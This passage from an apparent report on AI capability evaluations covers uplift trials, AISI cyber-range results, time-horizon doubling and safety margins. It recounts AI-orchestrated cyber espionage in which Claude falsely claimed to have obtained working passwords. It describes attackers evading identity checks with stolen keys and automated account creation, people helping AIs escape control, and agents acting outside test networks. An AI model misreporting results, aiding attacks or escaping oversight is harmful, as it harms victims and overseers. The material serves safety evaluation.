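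METR cautiously concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it well. The evidence for this is modest. Each success rate had a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could have been from about zero to 16 points. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it didn't try many obvious techniques. METR may also have overestimated the large gain from OpenAI's training, because it spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the raw model.

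The finding about the raw model is more useful for safety. Anyone who had tested GPT-4 before OpenAI's further training would have seen an agent that failed 95 percent of the time, even though that training was enough to make it much better. This is a particular concern for models with published weights.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of measuring such gains in training compute, in order to compare improvements on tests with different scales. Suppose a new tool improves the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*. If a model without the tool would need training compute *C′* to perform equally well, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat a version of GPT-3 on several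 tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some helped as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. The extra training they needed typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Anthropic once treated a fourfold rise in effective compute as a reason for a new safety assessment, and many of these improvements had a larger effect than that on the tasks they helped with.

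But a gain of five on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute, because more training tends to improve nearly everything, while a calculator, for example, improves arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. They also didn't know how well the improvements would combine. Eli and Joel, working on risk assessment for SaferAI, later tried to forecast how these gains would grow over time and concluded that the existing data were insufficient.

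Larger token budgets can similarly be converted into equivalent increases in training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much compute while working to perform equally well. The increase from 2 million to 50 million tokens in AISI's illustration is also a factor of 25, so at this rate it would improve performance about as much as training the model with ten times the compute. The rate varies between tasks, and MIRI found that performance eventually stopped rising with budget for models from every period it examined.

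### When more effort turns a stall into a success

The largest gains mostly came from giving an agent something basic that it had lacked in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't remember its own reasoning, Opus 4.7 would have needed at least 25 times the budget that many software tests allow, and the raw GPT-4 hadn't learned to follow instructions. METR's experiments started with well-trained models, adequate memory and fairly large budgets, and further work brought little gain.

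The scaffolds of late 2024 fit this pattern less well, because the simple agents they outperformed weren't obviously missing anything. Perhaps the scaffolds supplied planning and checking that later models could do unaided. That would explain why the gap narrowed, but AISI's comparison can't confirm it.

It's often hard to see what an agent is missing until someone supplies it. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol thought for a long time before each move and made little progress, which looks like a real limit of the model. OpenAI investigated because the same model had beaten much more complicated games. An evaluator testing a dangerous ability may have no such comparison to prompt an investigation.

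Feedback also affects whether more effort will help. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting an agent answer repeatedly raised its score by 25 points when it learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. Many steps in a cyberattack provide this feedback. For example, an agent that tries a password learns whether it works. Unless failed attempts trigger an alarm, extra budget is therefore more likely to get an agent past a step like that than past one where the agent doesn't discover its mistake for days.

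Spending more may also fail to improve results on defensive work. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but on a test of security incident investigation, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with about a tenth of the tokens DeepSeek's models used. This compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a larger budget would have helped Opus 4.8.

Agents sometimes stall for reasons that have little to do with budget. Fifty times as many tokens would probably not have got the models in RepliBench past the identity check, but a better image tool might have. A website that blocks automated visitors would also keep blocking an agent with a very large budget, unless the agent found another way in.

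AISI now tests models at several budgets to tell whether a model failed because it is weak or because its budget was too small. If the hardest task a model can solve keeps getting harder as the budget grows, the evaluators haven't found its limit. Even when a larger budget stops helping, the scaffold may still be limiting the agent.

Evaluators also have to decide how far to raise budgets and improve scaffolds. METR's rule is to budget at least twice the cost of human labour. A 14-hour task at $50 an hour would therefore need at least $1,400, which is 140 times the average cost of AISI's runs at 50 million tokens. Davidson and colleagues suggest keeping a safety margin below the dangerous level instead of trying to find every improvement first. The margin would have to cover cheaper computing as well as better methods, because a criminal group may be able to afford a budget that only a government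 can afford today once prices fall.

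## When a person supplies the missing step

If a website blocks an agent for being automated, a person can create an account in a few minutes and give the agent the password. METR's researchers did this for most tasks in their 2023 pilot to see what the agents could do next, and someone planning an attack could do the same.

### What people find easy and agents don't

The practical steps that stop agents often involve identity, payment or physical work. Banks design identity checks to let real people through, and most adults can pass one with documents they already have. Most adults can also pay by card and collect a parcel. An agent's failure at a step like this is almost no evidence that a person working with it would fail too.

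People often fail at things that agents do well. Suppose a path has two independent steps, writing a program and opening an account. The agent succeeds 90 percent of the time at the first step and 1 percent at the second, and a person's success rates are reversed. An evaluator who tested them separately would see each complete the path only 0.9 percent of the time. If each does the step they are better at, they complete it 81 percent of the time.

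Real pairs may do worse than this, because the person has to know when to take over and when to trust the agent. They may do better, because the person can correct the agent partway through a step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, agents attempting long cyberattacks run irrelevant commands, lose track of their progress and fail to recover from simple errors unless a person steps in. It warns that tests can understate the risk of cyberattacks when the AI fails at something a person could easily do.

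### Risks that need autonomy and risks that don't

An agent's failure to complete a step alone matters most when the danger is that it will act without human help. One such danger is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that this would probably require an AI system to carry out complex plans on its own over long periods. In February 2026, the report gave identity checks as an example of a step towards self-replication that models could not reliably complete. If nobody will complete the check for the agent, its failure is evidence of safety.

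But the same review considers people who would deliberately help an AI system escape human control, either out of malice or because they had become attached to it and thought its restrictions were wrong. Nobody knows how common such people are.

A user can also supply the missing step without meaning any harm. Businesses let agents open accounts, make payments and run programs because this makes the agents more useful. AISI has found that people increasingly trust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. An agent that cannot open a cloud-computing account may be working inside one that its owner opened. A safety case that relies on the agent's failure at sign-up therefore has to specify which accounts and permissions the agent will have in use.

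In misuse, a person who wants the harm is involved from the start, so the relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much the agent adds to what that person can do. Testing the agent alone doesn't measure uplift, but it gives some evidence about scale, because an attacker whose agent needs regular help can run fewer attacks at once than one whose agent needs none.

### Guided and unguided runs

In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of help by running eight models on 40 capture-the-flag exercises from professional competitions, with and without guidance. In the unguided runs, they asked the agent only for the hidden string. In the guided runs, they first asked a series of questions that led towards it, such as which file contained a flaw. Each model had one attempt at each exercise.

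| Model | Found the string without guidance | Found the string with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 70b Chat | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Four models did better with guidance, three did worse, and one did the same. The average rose from 9.7 to 10.9 percent, which is half an exercise out of 40. Most of the individual differences are only one or two exercises and could easily be due to chance.

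Guidance more clearly raised the difficulty of the exercises the best models could solve. Without it, no model solved any exercise that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. With it, GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three attempts and a more flexible connection to the command line, solved one that had taken just over two hours. Every model failed the hardest exercise, which had taken nearly 25 hours, even with guidance.

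These results are a poor guide to what a human partner could add. The questions steered the agent but left all the work to it, as did the expert hints that Google DeepMind scored, whereas a partner could do the difficult step. The limits on actions also differed between runs. An unguided agent could take 15 actions in total, while a guided one could take five per question, or 25 in an exercise with five questions. By 2026 leading models had solved the benchmark, which leaves almost no room for guidance to improve their scores.

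### Trials that compare people with and without AI

To measure uplift directly, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory experiment. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet.

Even the low end of that interval is a large effect, but odds are easy to misread. If 10 percent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34 percent of the AI group had done so, not 47 percent.

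*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports another large effect. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted without AI. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and just ten novices did all the written and multiple-choice work.

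The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices who were using them. In those cases, the novices failed to get the best out of the models, so testing the models alone would have overstated what the two could do together. When an agent stalls on a sign-up form, evaluators risk the opposite error of underestimating what it could do with a person's help.

Neither result shows that the novices could have done the work in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but according to a post published by METR (2026), nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

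*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading models of the time, with some of the usual safety filters switched off, while the other half could use only the internet.

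The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned the trial around a large effect, and a separate panel of experts and experienced forecasters also expected one.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

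The AI group did no better, and more than 90 percent of each group failed. The physical work that an agent can't do also stopped most of the people, with or without advice from an AI model.

With only nine successes, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The AI group's success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

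The trial showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. On the task of growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

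The models were least useful on a task that required exact genetic sequences, because they often got the sequences wrong. Novices with AI asked for materials sooner than novices without it but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, novices with AI came to think it less useful, and novices without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

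AISI's own laboratory studies had more positive results. Novices succeeded at hard tasks with an AI model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship on the one task where they looked for it. AISI's account doesn't describe the tasks or give success rates, so the randomised trial is the better evidence for now, at least about novices and mid-2025 models.

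The trial's result may not hold for newer models or for people experienced in laboratory work. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst case. An experienced biologist might need help only with the parts that the AI does well. The trial was also easier than the real task in one respect, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials.

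It is useful for evaluators to compare the steps that stop the agent with the steps that stop the person in the risk model. If the attacker is an ordinary adult, an agent's failure at an identity check should count for very little as evidence of safety. Its inability to do bench work should count for much more if the attacker is a novice, because most novices in this trial couldn't do the work either.

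### Attacks in which people did a small share of the work

The clearest case of people and an agent completing a harmful task together is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

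Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to using them, and decided what to take. In one example from Anthropic's full account, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

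Claude also made mistakes that could have ended an unsupervised run. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An evaluator testing the same agent without human help might have seen it fail after relying on an invalid password and concluded that it couldn't carry out such an attack.

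The case shows that a small amount of human work can be enough. It is weaker evidence that the people supplied an ability the agent lacked, because much of their work was giving permission. A state-backed group might want to approve each escalation even if its agent could make the decision well. The estimate of 10 to 20 percent also measures effort, not skill. These were well-resourced professionals who had built their own software to direct the agent, and a novice who spent the same amount of time might have achieved nothing. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an outside analysis, describes the operation's actual impact as unknown.

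In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited this campaign and stated that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish by itself. These statements are compatible, though only the second sounds reassuring. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the absence of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers already use AI to find and exploit weaknesses.

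By late 2026 this way of working had spread well beyond state-backed groups. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen material. One group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. In another case, criminals stole login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

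Some of these attackers had also got around obstacles that stop agents in tests. Several ran their AI models on access keys stolen from other customers, who received the bill. One group had an automated system that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got past their identity checks and stored the accounts for later use. A person who sets up something like this supplies the missing step once, and every later run can use it. A test in which each run starts without an account doesn't represent that situation.

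Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so the sample can't show how often misuse succeeds or how many would-be attackers gave up. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

### What a human helper costs

The need for a helper still offers some protection because a person's time is limited. If people do 10 to 20 percent of the work and their time is the only constraint, a group can run five to ten times as many operations as it could without AI. That is a serious increase, but a fully autonomous agent would remove the limit on human time.

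Some help also requires skill. Anyone can open an account, but checking whether an agent has really found a weakness takes someone who understands the system. One explanation Hong and colleagues suggest for their result is that novices may not recognise a wrong answer. An unskilled attacker could ask a second AI model to check, but that model might make the same mistakes as the agent.

Sources disagree about how much skill attackers still need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it unclear whether AI had enabled any substantial attack that was too sophisticated for the attackers to carry out on their own. Seven months later, Anthropic concluded that individuals were running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic had more recent cases to draw on, but only from attacks it had detected.

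For biological and chemical weapons, the obstacles are harder for a helper to remove. Some experts argue that novices still face significant barriers in obtaining equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, for example, can screen orders whether a person or an agent places them. A developer can reasonably rely on such barriers in a safety case if it has evidence that they stop people and doesn't infer this from an agent's failure.

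People who supply the missing step can also get caught, and fear of being identified may stop an attacker from starting. The length of the 2025 spying campaign eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days the company banned the accounts it identified and alerted the affected organisations. In the later cases, it traced some operators to a particular university and to a job application.

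This protection is much weaker when the attacker runs a model with published weights on their own computers. No developer can monitor the agent or close the account, and the attacker can spend as long as they like on the steps the agent can't do.

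## How quickly bottleneck steps have been overcome

An attacker whose agent gets stuck can find a human helper or wait for a better model. A failed step therefore protects people only until a model can complete it, and evaluators can measure how long that takes only by giving successive models the same test. AISI has done this with The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

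### From two steps to thirty-two

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to 9.8 for the newest, Claude Opus 4.6. Models got further with larger token budgets, and the best single run reached 22 steps, but no model completed every step.

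AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this model, which Anthropic had just announced, completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts.

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
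| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first finished in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI's figure in May was 3 of 10. About three months after Opus 4.6 came out, models from two companies could finish a test that no earlier model had finished.

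### What a reader could have concluded in February

The February result was good evidence that the models then available would rarely finish this attack. Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at 100 million tokens, though at 95 percent confidence its success rate could still be as high as 26 percent.

It was harder to tell how close the models were. The best run completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69 percent. But AISI estimated that those 22 steps were only about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need, so more than half of the work was still to come. (AISI's April post puts the whole attack at 20 hours, so these estimates are rough.)

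Extrapolating from the scores at 10 million tokens would have predicted the first success too late. The average rose by 8.1 steps in 18 months. At that pace, it would have reached 32 steps after another four years, in early 2030. If it had kept growing by the same proportion instead, it would have taken about another year, but a model completed all 32 steps after only two months.

Both calculations predicted completion too late, partly because they estimate when the average run will finish on a small budget. An attacker needs only one run to finish and can pay for a larger budget. The averages also don't show how uneven Mythos Preview's runs were. Its average of 22 steps includes three complete runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16.

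With so few runs, luck could explain some of the difference between these two models. If they had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still have had all three of the successes in their 20 combined attempts about one time in ten. The newer checkpoint's six successes make luck a much less likely explanation.

The February paper reported that each generation of models had done better than the last on the same budget, and that scores were still rising at 100 million tokens. Its results supported the claim that models at the time couldn't finish the attack reliably, but gave no grounds for expecting the next model to fail as well.

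### A bottleneck that hid the rest of the task

Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network at the time, has seven steps and ends in an attack on an industrial control system. The newest models in the February paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. Mythos Preview also failed to finish Cooling Tower in April.

The model had got stuck on the ordinary computing parts of the network, so AISI warned that its failure was weak evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint then finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

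The April version may already have been able to do the later steps, or the newer one may have improved at everything at once. The scores don't show which. AISI could have found out in April by starting some runs beyond the point where the model got stuck, as Google DeepMind did with its milestones.

The improvement also came without a new model release. AISI points out that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model, so a safety case needs to identify the exact version that evaluators tested. A developer that gives evaluators an early version and releases a later one can't assume the early version's failures still apply.

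### A network built to last longer

AISI next built a series of harder ranges (simulated networks for practice attacks). The hardest so far is Zero Energy, covered in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately plant a route through it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

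| OpenAI model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected models to take much longer to complete the range. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is evidence of their ability, not of what the public can do with them.

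Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a little less certain because AISI counts only completed runs. Even so, success rose from no runs with GPT-5.6 Sol to nearly every run with GPT-6 Astra.

The same two models scored much closer together on tests of separate skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the average success rate rose from 94 to 100 percent on network attack simulation and from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting software flaws. These were different tests, so they can't fully explain the Zero Energy result. But small gains in separate skills can matter a lot over a long task, because errors accumulate across its steps.

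Three simulated networks are a small sample. Evaluators also design such tests to be just beyond what current models can do, since a test that every model passes, or that none will pass for decades, is of little use. Models are therefore bound to pass some of these tests quickly.

### How quickly time horizons double

AISI also tracks progress on many shorter exercises, each testing a narrower cybersecurity skill. It uses them to estimate a model's time horizon at 80 percent success. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

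In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI couldn't yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of an even faster trend.

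METR's data on software tasks show a similar pace. AISI calculates that they imply a doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 210 days historically, falling to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The agreement between AISI and METR is reassuring but unsurprising, because software and cybersecurity are related skills and both organisations test many of the same models. The faster pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's update of early 2026, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. METR updated its results again in November 2026 and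 still found exponential improvement in some abilities.

### How long a safety margin lasts

Developers can allow for progress by keeping a safety margin below the level they consider dangerous. If a model's horizon is a quarter of that level, it has to double twice to reach it. This takes 16 months if the horizon doubles every 8 months, but only 9.4 months if it doubles every 4.7. In general, a horizon that starts at 1/*m* of the dangerous level and doubles every *T* months reaches that level in *T* × log₂(*m*) months.

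| Doubling time | Growth in six months | A fourfold margin lasts | A tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.7 times | 16 months | 27 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 2.4 times | 9.4 months | 16 months |
| 4.2 months (METR's software tasks) | 2.7 times | 8.4 months | 14 months |

A developer who set a fourfold margin in November 2025 would have expected it to last until March 2027. Three months later, AISI's new estimate would have moved that date to about September 2026, and the models released that spring would have moved it even earlier. A tenfold margin would have lasted only about six months longer.

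AISI's estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the fourfold margin would last 8.2 to 10 months.

An error in measuring the starting point could do more harm. A larger token budget lengthened the best models' horizon about sevenfold on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, so a fourfold margin measured with the smaller budget might disappear when the budget is raised, even without a new model.

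Human completion times are another source of error, because evaluators use them to measure task length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make the measured horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, a fourfold margin is actually 1.7-fold and, at METR's doubling rate, lasts 3.4 months instead of 8.4.

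Experienced forecasters have underestimated the pace too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast Cotra made on January 14, 2026, when the best model could complete five-hour software tasks about half the time. Cotra expected that task length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated it at about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought the forecast was much too low.

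The surprising result for one model, Opus 4.6, is modest evidence, because METR's confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, the model would have hardly improved on its predecessor. Still, a developer choosing a safety margin has more to lose from underestimating the speed of progress than from overestimating it.

A margin in hours is also useful only if the task is hard for the model because it is long. An adult can pass a bank's identity check in minutes, but every model in RepliBench failed one. Doubling times can't be used to predict when a model will pass it. A developer who relies on a step like that has to test each new model on the step itself.

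### Why the newest horizons are hard to measure

Models have become too good for AISI's tests. Only six of the exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the 2.5 million token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the same limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

To estimate a model's horizon, evaluators need tasks that it sometimes fails. If it succeeds at everything, they know only that its horizon is beyond their longest task. AISI keeps the token limit low partly because, without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate horizons. Using the same limit for every model also makes the results comparable over time.

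The limit of 2.5 million tokens is useful for measuring progress but unsuitable for deciding whether a model is safe. AISI says that the limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, and it allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. Newer models also gain more from large token budgets than older ones do, so a low limit may hide some of the progress between generations.

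METR has the same shortage of long tasks. Most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Longer tasks are expensive to build and to time. AISI timed people on just over a third of its exercises and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few measured times for the six longest exercises.

The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a steady relation between task length and difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rose for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30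 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Some of the rapid growth in early horizons may therefore reflect a range in which longer tasks are not much harder. The same finding weakens a fourfold margin at short horizons, because a model with a 5-minute horizon could reach 20 minutes with very little real improvement. The margin might give much more protection with a model that has already passed 30 minutes.

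### Progress on other kinds of task

Progress has also been rapid outside cybersecurity. When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in March 2026, the best models scored below 1 percent. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard scaffold.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model set new records on tests of computer and browser use. These abilities are directly relevant to obstacles such as sign-up forms, where METR's phishing agent got stuck in 2023. The best scores on AISI's tests of the parts of self-replication also rose, from below 5 percent to above 60 percent in about two and a half years.

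Most of these tests have answers that a computer can check, which may make progress look faster than it is elsewhere. Developers can use reinforcement learning more easily where checking is automatic, as in programming and mathematics, than where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

METR added some tasks of that kind for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

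*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports a similar result for ordinary office work. Six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

These results show that models are still weak at some things, but each is a single measurement, so it can't show how quickly models are improving. A model may get much better at designing tests before anyone considers one of its designs useful. Similarly, no model completed a full run of The Last Ones until April 2026, although the number of completed steps had been rising for well over a year.

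Irregular has stronger evidence of slow progress because it gave the same tests to two models. In its tests of evading detection, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52 percent. The same two models differed greatly on Zero Energy. An attack that has to stay hidden for weeks may therefore remain difficult for longer than one that only has to get into a network. But this is one comparison between two models, and a skill that barely improves in one generation may still improve a lot in the next.

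### Slower progress in real work

Evidence from inside AI companies is also a reason to be cautious about the fastest trends. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. One forecast put the best models' horizon at 26.7 hours, at 80 percent success, on September 1, 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

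According to Naam, OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If dangerous tasks are as messy as research inside a company, a safety margin might last longer than the doubling times suggest.

However, the 80 percent threshold makes the difference look particularly large. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. An employer may have little use for an agent that fails half of its assignments, but an attacker who can try again after each failure might be satisfied with a much lower success rate.

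OpenAI's results also varied by type of work, with its agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing code that serves models to users. An average horizon would hide such a difference, so an evaluator estimating how long a bottleneck will last should give more weight to past results on the same kind of work than to the general trend.

### What an undefended network leaves out

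The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easier than most real targets. AISI gave the agent network access at the start, so it didn't have to break in. Nobody was defending the network, and the agent wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

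Neither success nor failure on these networks guarantees the same result in every real attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes an objection from sceptics, who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. That is some evidence that high scores don't immediately lead to great damage, but weaker evidence about what the model can do, because safeguards and the risk of getting caught may have discouraged attackers.

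Zero Energy removed part of this uncertainty by adding stronger security. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, but Irregular found that the model didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. The two evaluators evidently tested against different levels of defence.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured how an active defender affects attacking agents. On several sets of simulated networks with no defender, the agents succeeded between 41 and 100 percent of the time. The paper then tested some networks with a defender built on Opus 4.6. In one scenario, the defender kept the attackers out of all 15 computers. In another, the attackers still captured computers, but they captured 45 percent fewer and took three times as long.

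In mid-2026, developers and AISI reported that agents had also acted on systems outside the simulated networks during tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) and a statement by OpenAI describe these incidents.

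## How developers have used the inference in release decisions

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before it knows how long models will keep failing a bottleneck step. Each test the model passes leaves the developer with less evidence that the model is safe. In one well-documented case, Anthropic was running short of tests that Claude Opus 4.6 clearly failed when it released the model in February 2026.

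### Tests that Opus 4.6 had outgrown

One of Anthropic's capability thresholds at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have to protect it with strong security against theft and write a case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own.

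Anthropic built automated research tests to show that its models were below this threshold, reasoning that a model that fails at short, well-defined research tasks can't do a researcher's whole job. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company ran 30 trials of each test, tried several versions of the model, including some without safety training, and usually kept the highest score. These steps make a failure fairly informative, but Opus 4.6 no longer failed most of the tests.

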